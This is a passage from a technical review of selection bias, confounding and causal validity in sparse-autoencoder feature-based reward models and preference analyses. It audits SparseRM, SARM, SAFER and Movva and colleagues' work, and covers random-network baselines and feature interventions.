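| Scheel and colleagues: first hypothesis supported | 96% | 44% |
| Kaplan and Irvin: trials showing a benefit | 57% | 8% |

The last two rows compare different studies, so registration may not explain the whole gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for their less likely hypotheses, and heart treatments had already improved by 2000, leaving less room for new drugs to help. The first two rows compare each study with its replication, so they are better evidence that the original estimates were too high.

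Preregistration would do less for a feature screen than these figures suggest. Fixing the layer, the score and the number of features in advance would remove the bias from trying several versions of the screen. But most of the inflation comes from the ranking itself, whether or not anyone planned it. Cureton could have preregistered every step of his procedure and still obtained 0.82. A useful plan would also have to name the held-out data on which the researcher will measure the selected features.

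### Why machine learning benchmarks held up

Machine learning seemed likely to have the same problem, because thousands of researchers had spent years comparing their image classifiers on the same public test sets and publishing the versions that scored best. If they had fitted the noise in those test sets, newer models should have lost much of their advantage over older ones when tested on new images.

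Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and the gains from weaker to stronger models were larger on the new test sets than on the old ones. Overfitting to the old test sets would have made those gains smaller. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

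Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a selection effect in the new test set. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old set's difficulty by asking several people whether each image fitted its label, then choosing new images with the same level of agreement as the old ones. These ratings were noisy, and the new images came from a pool of lower average quality, so a high rating for a new image was more likely to be due to luck than one for an old image. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

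Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants submit predictions and see their score on one part of the test data. The organisers keep another part for the final ranking. Entrants could submit many times and adjust their models to the public score, but the public and final scores were mostly close, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

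These results are reassuring for some of the choices in a feature-based reward model. Suppose a builder makes a finished tool for each of 36 layers, all with a true accuracy of 65%, and picks the one that scores highest on 2,000 held-out pairs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is about 1.1 points. If the 36 tools made independent errors, the winner's measured accuracy would be about 2.3 points too high. Tools built from neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same pairs, and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors would reduce this to about 1 point. Horia Mania and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models also make similar errors, and argued that this helps to explain why the test set stayed reliable despite repeated use.

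Ranking features differs from comparing image classifiers. Researchers trained the classifiers on separate data and used the test set only to compare complete models, whose accuracies often differed by many times the sampling error. In a feature screen, the builder uses the labels to choose which features go into the tool. Thousands of candidates have nearly equal scores, and the builder adds together hundreds of the top scorers, so the chance inflation in their scores accumulates.

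In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how the same kind of leaderboard fails quickly when an entrant uses its scores to select submissions. The entrant submits random guesses many times, keeps every submission that scores above 50%, and takes a majority vote of those. With 700 submissions and a public test set of 4,000 two-way labels, the earlier approximation gives the vote an accuracy of about 59% on the public labels. The vote would still be right half the time on the labels the organisers kept back.

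## Audit of published reward models and preference analyses

Builders of feature-based tools often rank features and compare finished versions, so how far a reported figure can be trusted depends on which data they used for each choice. Four published tools cover the main designs. Liu and colleagues screen a very large dictionary with few labels, while *SAFER* screens with about a hundred times as many labels as they do. Zhang and colleagues use every feature, and Movva and colleagues use a dictionary so small that they hardly need to screen it.

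### How much a screen adds to accuracy

SparseRM, which Liu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the closest real case to the running example of 1,000 pairs and 256 kept features. It selects features by difference in firing rate, half from each side of the preference. The paper doesn't state the dictionary's width, but it lists feature 86,761 for the model Gemma-2-9B, so the dictionary was probably the 131,072-feature version from Gemma Scope, the open suite that supplied the SAEs. If all of those features were null and independent, then by the earlier approximation the best 256 would appear 96% accurate on the 1,000 pairs used to pick them.

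The reported accuracies come from other pairs. Liu and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used 1,000 for training, 250 for validation and 1,250 for testing. For two safety datasets, SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming, they used 1,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation.

The scoring head in SparseRM does not read the features' activations. For each selected feature, it reads the projection of the model's activation vector onto that feature's decoder direction, a number that is usually not zero even when the feature is silent. Liu and colleagues compared this with three other inputs on Gemma-2-9B:

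| Input to the scoring head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Random directions do almost as well as selected ones. The screen adds 1.4, 2.2 and 2.9 percentage points, an average of 2.2, while random directions score about 41 points above chance. The gain looks larger as a share of errors, since the screen removes 18% to 31% of the errors made with random directions. Selected directions also score nearly as high as the whole activation vector. With about 1,000 test pairs, each difference has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so only the TruthfulQA gain is clear by itself, but chance is unlikely to explain all three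 gains.

Liu and colleagues don't say which pairs they used to rank the features. If they included the test pairs, the ranking could have inflated the accuracy of the selected directions but not that of the random ones. Any inflation is at most the 1.4 to 2.9 points between the two rows, unless the selected directions are really worse than random ones.

The same comparison shows that the accuracy is poor evidence about individual features. A head that uses directions with no known meaning is nearly as accurate, and the activations of the selected features do about as well as random projections. The feature names describe those activations, so someone who explains a SparseRM score by listing the names is not describing the numbers the head uses.

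The paper also doesn't explain how the random directions were chosen. If they came from the dictionary, the comparison isolates the value of the ranking. If they were arbitrary vectors, some of the gain may come from using dictionary directions, regardless of how they were ranked.

To show that the features are interpretable, Liu and colleagues looked up machine-written descriptions of the top ten features for TruthfulQA and judged four to be directly about whether a statement is correct. Two of these fit well ("Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks"), but the other two concern jokes and concluding statements. A comparison with ten random features would have shown how often such matches occur by chance.

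### Settings, splits and transfer

Liu and colleagues compared three layers of Gemma-2-9B, several values of $K$ and three loss functions, but they don't say which pairs they used for these comparisons. The figures for the version they chose are the same in the comparisons as in the final results, which suggests that they used the same pairs to choose that version and to report its results.

The resulting bias is probably small. By the earlier calculation for 36 layers, the score of the best of 20 equally good versions would be overstated by about 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on how similar their errors are. This bias matters little for an accuracy of 94%, but it matters for a gain of 1.4 points over random directions, because the settings were tuned for the selected directions. The choice of loss function alone made a difference of 0.4, 1.5 and 2.2 points between the best option and the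 Bradley–Terry loss.

The TruthfulQA training and test sets may also share questions. The benchmark has 817 questions, so 2,500 pairs is about three per question. If Liu and colleagues split the pairs at random instead of by question, about 64% of the test pairs would share a question with at least one training pair. The head could then score some test pairs correctly because the same answers appeared in training. This would raise the accuracy for every input in the table, including random directions.

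Their most interesting claim is that selected directions transfer better to new text than the whole activation vector does. To test it, they had Gemma write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of many questions. A reward model then discarded the pairs in which it preferred the supposedly incorrect answer, and the remaining pairs served to fine-tune Gemma. The fine-tuned model's scores were:

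| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Reward model using the whole activation vector | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

SparseRM leads the dense version by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. On 1,000 test pairs, the two safety scores have standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.5 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these errors suggest because both models were tested on the same pairs, but the paper gives one figure per setting and no error bars. Liu and colleagues also ran five rounds of fine-tuning and reported the checkpoint with the best evaluation accuracy. Taking the best of five could add 0.5 to 1.5 points to a safety score. If they did this for every reward model, most of the bias cancels in the comparison.

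As further support, they showed that generated and training texts have higher cosine similarity in the 256 projections than in the full activation vectors. But similarities in two different spaces aren't directly comparable. For example, if many of the selected directions point roughly the same way, all texts will look more alike in the projections. Neither test included random directions. If 256 random directions transferred equally well, the benefit would come from giving the head fewer inputs, not from the screen.

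### Giving every feature a weight

Zhang and colleagues' reward model, SARM, runs a response through the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and encodes the final token with an SAE of 65,536 features. They fitted one weight per feature on 80,000 preference pairs, without ranking the features first. At most 192 features are active on any one response, so each score has a short list of contributions.

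SARM does not select a subset of features, so it has no list of correlations inflated by selection. It could still overfit, because its head has almost as many weights as there are training pairs, and training also adjusts the lower layers of the language model. A separate benchmark would reveal this overfitting. On RewardBench 2, a public test in which a reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses, SARM scored 73.6, while the best conventional reward model of similar origin in the comparison scored 71.8.

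Zhang and colleagues also used this benchmark to compare settings, which in principle makes it validation data, but they gained no advantage from doing so. They tried five dictionary widths on a smaller model and adopted the one that scored lowest, at 62.5 against a best of 63.9. The layer they chose was not the best either.

Replacing the pretrained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. So the pretrained dictionary helps, though less than its central role in the design might suggest. Almost half of the drop came from one of the benchmark's six parts, which tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers.

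The feature names deserve more caution than the benchmark score. After training, Zhang and colleagues collected texts that activated each feature from another preference dataset, RM-Bench, and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. They present ten features whose weights have the expected sign, such as a positive weight for ethical considerations and a negative one for harmful advice. They don't say how they chose these ten from tens of thousands of features. Choosing the features with the largest weights would be a form of selection, even after training. They also report the weights without error bars.

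The descriptions are also loose. The same sentence, about making a program easier to maintain, is an example for both the "Calculations and programming" and "General advice" features. The preference labels had some influence on what the features respond to, because Zhang and colleagues kept the SAE encoder fixed while training the reward model but changed the layers that feed it. The features may therefore no longer mean what they meant when the SAE learned them from web text, so Zhang and colleagues were right to wait until after this training to name them.

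One of their checks is a fair held-out test, though of only one feature, because it uses separate datasets for selection and testing. They used the safety questions in RM-Bench to find the feature most associated with safe responses, increased its weight, and measured the effect on RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred safety responses rose, and other scores barely changed. Increasing a feature's weight always changes the scores of texts on which it fires, so the useful finding is that this feature fires mostly on safe responses in a new dataset.

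### Using features to edit the training data

*SAFER* starts from an existing reward model and uses features to find influential training examples. The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, and an SAE with 16,384 features on the models' activations. They scored each feature by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activation on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. After GPT-4o had rated the top features for relevance to safety, 32 remained.

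Chance plays a much smaller role here than in SparseRM. With 102,000 independent pairs, a null correlation has a standard deviation of 0.003, a tenth of its size with 1,000 pairs. The top feature scored 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active on chosen responses as on rejected ones. Length is a more plausible problem, because the totals add up activations at the end of every sentence. If chosen responses had more sentences, many features would score higher just because of that. The GPT-4o step should remove features that only track length.

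That step doesn't guarantee correct names. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as responding to text that engages in or promotes harmful content, but the feature is more active on the preferred responses, which are mostly the safer ones. It may well respond to refusals that mention harm. Conversely, the description of one feature on the unsafe list emphasises respect, consent and avoiding harm.

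The researchers then used the 32 features to rank the training pairs by how strongly each one favours safe behaviour. In one experiment they flipped the labels of the top pairs, and in another they deleted the bottom pairs. Each time they trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The results for the smaller of their two models were:

| Change to the training data | Safety score | Chat score |
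|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Flip 5% of labels at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Flip the 5% of labels that *SAFER* ranks highest | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Delete 4% of pairs at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Delete the 4% of pairs that *SAFER* ranks lowest | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Selection bias cannot explain the effect of flipping labels. The researchers did not use the benchmark to rank the features or pairs, and a 20-point drop is far larger than the noise. They also tried 11 variants that changed settings such as the layer, dictionary size and number of features. Flipping 5% of the labels reduced the safety score to between 63 and 80 in all 11. When they ranked the pairs by GPT-4o-mini's ratings instead, the safety score was almost unchanged, so using the features revealed something that this simpler method did not.

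The benefit of deleting pairs is less certain. The gain of 1.9 points is the best result from five deletion shares, ranging from 2% to 10%. Averaged over all five, the design beats random deletion by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger one, and it is ahead in all ten comparisons. But the 11 variants, tested only on the smaller model, beat random deletion by an average of 0.5 points. The researchers compared all these designs on the benchmark they used for the main result, so part of the chosen design's lead is probably luck. The paper also gives the safety score for deleting 8% of pairs as 93.38 in one table and 92.86 in another, a difference about as large as the variants' average gain over random deletion.

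### A dictionary of 32 features

Movva and colleagues want to explain what a preference dataset contains, and they use prediction only to check the explanation. They convert both responses in a pair to vectors with a text-embedding model, subtract one from the other, and train an SAE on the differences without using the preference labels. The SAE has 32 features, of which about four are active on a typical pair. The researchers then test which features predict the label, so each dataset has 32 candidates instead of tens of thousands. Even if all 32 were unrelated to the label, the largest correlation in a dataset of 10,000 pairs would be only about 0.02.

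Using a smaller dictionary reduces coverage. On the Community Alignment dataset, the dictionary of 32 features yielded 24 distinct and well-described features, while a dictionary of 128 yielded 72.

Movva and colleagues also test the feature descriptions statistically. They give GPT-5 five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and have it describe what distinguishes the responses, and they do this five times with different pairs. For each description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits it better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's activation. They keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that fidelity isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

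The correction does not account for the choice among five descriptions. The required fidelity is about 0.18 when correcting for 32 attempts and about 0.21 when correcting for all 160. Since the average fidelity is 0.33, the omission probably matters little. The correction also applies only to the descriptions, so it can show that a description fits its feature but not that the feature predicts preference.

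Movva and colleagues address that question with their length-controlled regression, and some of the effects are large. In LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and structured formatting raises it by 19. Noise among 32 candidates cannot produce effects of this size in a large dataset, but confounds other than length remain possible. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers the predicted chance of winning by 34 points. After reading examples, they concluded that judges disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts.

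The features predict preferences moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter language model. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A regression on 32 features has very little room to fit noise in thousands of pairs, so overfitting is not a concern for these figures.

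Another of Movva and colleagues' headline results is that 47 of 50 features significantly predict preference. They picked the ten features with the largest effects in each of five datasets and tested each group of ten together. They used the same labels for picking and testing, which is double dipping. But five datasets of pure noise would give only about 8 significant features out of 50, so most of the 47 must be real. A similar regression that explicitly controls for length found 43 significant features.

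Three outside machine learning researchers then rated the 47 descriptions. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this evaluation a basic "sniff test". The raters saw no descriptions of null features for comparison, so the result doesn't show that they could tell real preferences from merely plausible ones.

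Two other checks used information that had no role in finding the features. In the first, some Community Alignment annotators had explained why they preferred a response. A language model found a match among the four active features for 60% of these explanations, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. In the second, the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, up from 8.9% (chance is 25%).

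It is less clear whether others can find the same features. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random seed, and reported closely matching features both times. But *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty replicating their features, regardless of the embedding model or the SAE's settings. That study mainly used activations from a small Llama model, which may capture less about a response's meaning than a dedicated embedding model. The researchers eventually got usable features by also training the SAE to predict the categories they wanted to explain. This means the dictionary is again learned partly from labels and could overfit to them.

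### Designs that avoid a preference screen

Several tools from 2026 find features without ranking them against preference labels. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, produces pairs of responses that deliberately differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them in an existing reward model. Because the researchers control what differs within a pair, confounds are less of a problem than in ordinary preference data. They can also easily produce new pairs to check the selected features.

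*BiasReducer* (2026) trains an SAE-like network on the differences between chosen and rejected activations, and assigns some of the network's dimensions in advance to attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence. This avoids having to search thousands of features for one that seems to fit. But preferred responses are often both longer and more confident, so the training still has to separate attributes that occur together.

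The *reward-lens* library (2026) ranks features by how closely their decoder directions align with the weights of the reward model's output layer. This calculation uses no labels, so chance patterns in a new preference sample cannot raise a feature's rank. But the output layer was trained on preference labels and may have fit noise in them, so the features it rewards may differ from what people prefer.

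Other new tools still use labels to find features or train a classifier, so testing them on separate data matters more. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) uses probes to find a small set of neurons that predict whether a model is on course for a correct answer. It reports that these neurons also work on other datasets and models, which would be unlikely if they had been selected for noise in one dataset. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains a classifier on 16,384 SAE features to detect cases where a reward model's preferences are unstable, and sets aside a random 30% of the data for testing. It also trains the same classifier on raw activations, a useful baseline for judging what the SAE adds. *YFPO* (2026) uses the average activation of selected mathematics neurons as a reward signal.

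### Which figures selection could inflate

The four main tools differ most in the number of labels per candidate feature, but the bias in a reported figure also depends on whether it was computed on the data used to select features.

| | SparseRM (Liu and colleagues) | SARM (Zhang and colleagues) | *SAFER* | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | Probably 131,072 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 32 per dataset |
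| Labelled pairs for training or screening | 1,000 per task | 80,000 | About 102,000 | Varies by dataset |
| Features used | 256 | All | 32 | About 20 per dataset after checking descriptions |
| Selection rule | Difference in firing rate | None | Difference in activation, then GPT-4o's rating | Fidelity of the description |
| Data used to compare settings | Not stated, probably the reported pairs | RewardBench 2, without choosing the best scores | RewardBench | Mainly the quality of the descriptions |
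| Tests on separate data | Accuracy of the finished tool | Benchmark score and one safety feature | Retrained reward models | Annotators' explanations and a retrained reward model |
| Selection could inflate | The gain over random directions, the small lead in transfer and the apparent relevance of named features | The apparent importance of the ten named features | The gain from deleting pairs | The count of 47, slightly |
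| Selection could not explain | Accuracy of about 90% with random directions | The benchmark score of 73.6 | The damage from flipping labels | The largest effects and the AUC of 0.672 |

By this standard, SparseRM is an accurate reward model with little evidence for its individual features. SARM is also a good reward model, but its feature names remain tentative. SAFER provides strong evidence that its features identify influential training pairs, and weaker evidence that deleting pairs improves a model. Movva and colleagues make the best-supported claims about individual features, although the replication problem leaves some doubt about how much those features depend on the embedding model.

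Liu and colleagues could fill the largest gap without collecting new labels by ranking the features on the training pairs alone, then measuring each selected feature's correlation on the 1,250 TruthfulQA test pairs. With that many pairs, the standard error would be about 0.03.

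## Controlled experiments: random networks, confounds and interventions

Remeasuring the selected features on new pairs shows how much of their correlation with preference was due to chance, but not what explains the rest. A feature can predict preference on new data because it tracks a confound such as length, or because it passes on information already in the words. Even a feature that tracks the intended property may have no effect when someone changes it. Researchers have separated these cases in experiments with untrained networks, known formatting cues, and features switched off one at a time.

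### Sentiment in an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated each layer's main directions of variation with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, which with 300 sentences requires a correlation of only about 0.11.

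This is the usual result of testing many candidates. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, to imitate a 2009 study in which a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs of people. They don't expect the correlations to remain significant after one. But a correction would not remove their second result, that a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation.

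The probe could do this because random weights scramble a text but preserve information about its words. An untrained network assigns each word a random starting vector, which is the same every time the word appears. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, and two random vectors of that length are nearly perpendicular, so the average over a sentence roughly preserves its word counts. A probe can learn from these counts that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

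Further random layers do surprisingly little harm. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose a few active causes $z$ produce the vector $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds the direction of each cause and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

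$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same causes are still active, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with such steps, and the output still looked like a sum of a few active causes.

A feature from a random network could therefore predict preferences on held-out pairs. This would undermine any claim that the feature shows what the language model has learned about people's preferences, though it would not be a statistical error and might not matter to a builder who wants only accuracy.

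### Testing against random networks

To support such a claim, a researcher has to beat random networks as well as chance. Méloux and colleagues describe a test for this:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the same method to $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, and record their scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$.
3. Compute

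$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is just under 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to get below 0.05. They tried the test on three labels, using BERT for the first two and Pythia-160M, a small open model, for the third.

| Label | Compared with chance | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
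| Part of speech of a word | Much better | Only the middle layers better, by a smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Much better | Final layers clearly better |

The sentiment experiment shows that beating chance is weak evidence of learned sentiment features, but it doesn't show that BERT has none. At the 5% level, a layer fails the test if five or more of the 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one. But each probe had 768 inputs and only 900 training sentences, so it may have overfitted badly, which would narrow the gap between trained and random networks. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers.

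Parts of speech are easier to explain, since most words have one usual part of speech and a probe that can identify the word can usually predict it. For places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers, the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. The gain is modest but highly significant because the random networks' scores vary so little.

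Each comparison rules out a different explanation. Shuffling the labels tests for chance. Randomising all the weights also accounts for information in the input, and randomising all but the embeddings isolates what the later layers add. A researcher can also rotate the activation vectors at random, which preserves all the information in a layer but destroys its individual features. Rotation does not affect an ordinary linear probe on the whole vector, but it would show a builder who screens features whether those particular directions matter. The SparseRM comparison used random directions for a similar purpose, and they came within about two points of the selected ones.

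### Interpretable features in random networks

Reward model builders often treat a clear description of a selected feature as a sign that the feature is real. Heap and colleagues tested this assumption by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the words marked in a set of texts fitted each description.

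For the largest model, the descriptions of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and scores fell to near chance. This supports the explanation that random networks preserve the identity of words, which an SAE can turn into features with accurate descriptions.

Most features in the random networks fired on one word or a few, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The description score did not reflect this difference, but a simple measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did.

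The finding has limits, since features from random networks scored clearly worse in the smallest models. An earlier study of chess-playing networks also found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its words are already sparse and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

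Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

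In the restricted version with movable directions, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some other, learned direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE can therefore learn a good deal under this restriction, so its high scores don't prove that the learned directions are meaningless.

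In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the activations well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth 43%, almost all of them common ones. If SAEs trained on real activations behave similarly, many rare properties that judges care about may have no dictionary feature of their own, and a screen could not find them with any amount of preference data.

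### A confound behind a clean separation

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* gives the most direct demonstration of selection and confounding together. The researchers collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers that a reasoning model produced during training, and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these answers. They measured how well the two classes separated with the silhouette score, which compares each answer's distance to its own class with its distance to the other. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation.

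Across all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that individually separated the classes with a silhouette above 0.1, and used a standard method to plot the texts in two dimensions. The score rose to 0.79 and the plot showed two clean clusters. They attribute the increase to the selection step and warn against treating it as evidence of a general separation.

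Label noise probably explains little of the separation. For a normally distributed feature to reach a silhouette of 0.1, its averages in the two classes must differ by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts in each class, chance differences between the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.045 on the same scale. The selected features therefore almost certainly differ between these classes. However, the score of 0.79 exaggerates the difference between the classes because it is calculated using only features selected to separate them.

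The features may be responding to differences in length, formatting or wording between high-reward and low-reward answers. High-reward answers had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for low-reward ones. They also put the final answer in a box more often (99% vs. 69%) and closed their reasoning section more often (100% vs. 83%). The box alone would give an AUC of 0.65. A classifier using only length and these two formatting cues reached 0.70, and one using the words of the text reached about 0.84. Neither classifier used the model's activations.

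The researchers conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether an answer is complete, not how good its reasoning is, which is plausible but not fully established by the figures. The three cues account for about 60% of the text classifier's improvement over chance, and their AUC varied by 0.20 between cross-validation folds. Removing digits and formatting cues from the text lowered the classifier's AUC only to 0.83, so other words also distinguish the classes. Some of these words may also reflect completeness, while others may reflect the topic or the quality of the reasoning.

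As a further control, the researchers repeated the analysis with an SAE trained on ordinary text instead of reward-selected answers. None of its features passed the 0.1 threshold, and the 50 that differed most between the classes gave a silhouette of only 0.02. So the clean clusters depended on the SAE's training data as well as on the feature selection. But the two training sets differed in more than the use of rewards, since one contained only reasoning answers and the other general text. The researchers note that an SAE trained on unfiltered reasoning answers would show whether the rewards mattered, but they have not yet trained one.

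Anyone building a reward model can, as in this study, fit a classifier to length and a few formatting cues. This takes minutes and shows how much of a feature-based score these simpler properties could explain.

### Changing a feature

A feature can predict an output without influencing it. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, yet changing the first feature alone has no effect on the output. No amount of such data can show which feature the output depends on, because the two features never differ.

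They prove a more general version. Write $H$ for the model's activations, $F(H)$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for an edit to the activations. For small edits, the average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. Now take a direction $\zeta$ in which the activations never vary across the data, and an observed activation $x_1$, and define a second model by

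$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x-x_1)$$

The two models give the same output on every observed activation, so they produce the same correlations, test statistics and probes. But the edit's average effect differs between them by $\bar u^\top\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. The data can therefore be compatible with any effect when an edit moves activations in unobserved directions.

The proof's practical importance depends on the data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical edit fell outside those directions. Activations from many thousands of varied prompts might cover every direction, in which case the proof would not apply. The example with two features would still be relevant, because features that nearly always occur together are hard to separate with a realistic amount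 of data.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing the gradient, or by making the edit and observing the result. In the earlier tests on single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect over 90% of the time, while probes did so at most 35% of the time.

Reading only the final token does not fully explain the probes' poor results. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely had this blind spot, but their signs still differed from the gradient's for 16–54% of features, and for about half on the two Gemma models. They also typically overstated the size of the effect by a factor of 3 to 18. The gradient is itself an approximation, and for most features it became inaccurate when the researchers pushed the feature to five times its highest normal activation.

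Correlation is also a poor way to choose which features to edit. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features by correlation or by gradient, then switched off each set. The sets selected by correlation changed the log-probability of the answer by 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. Those selected by gradient changed it by 0.31 to 2.17, and had the larger effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. These effects were measured on held-out prompts, so the winner's curse cannot explain the gap.

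Other studies found similar results. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested 300 SAE features, selected partly for their correlation with whether a model's answers were correct. Switching off one feature at a time changed the model's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering in all three models tested.

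A feature can be relevant even if intervening on it has a negligible effect. Méloux and colleagues describe a network with two units, $A$ and $B$, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing because the other keeps the output on, but switching off both removes the output. Groups of overlapping SAE features could behave like this. *CORAL* also tested steering with 50 to 300 features at once and found no improvement, so redundancy is probably not the whole explanation in that case.

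Correlation can still help find candidate features. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features by their correlation with task success, then tests whether steering with them improves performance. The steering test provides the causal evidence, but it is also a selection step, so the final improvement needs to be measured on data used in neither step.

To test a reward model, the experimenter often needs to change the response instead of the activations. For example, a builder may want to know whether judges would prefer the same answer if it were more polite. The builder can test this directly by writing pairs of answers that differ only in politeness and asking judges to choose between them. Switching off a politeness feature inside the network cannot show what the judges would prefer.

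### Names given after selection

Builders usually label features after selecting them, and the labels then shape how people interpret the reward. But a label can fit a feature well without identifying it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyzes a public set of 722 features from two models, all labelled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label still leaves about as much uncertainty about which feature it is as choosing among seven equally likely features.

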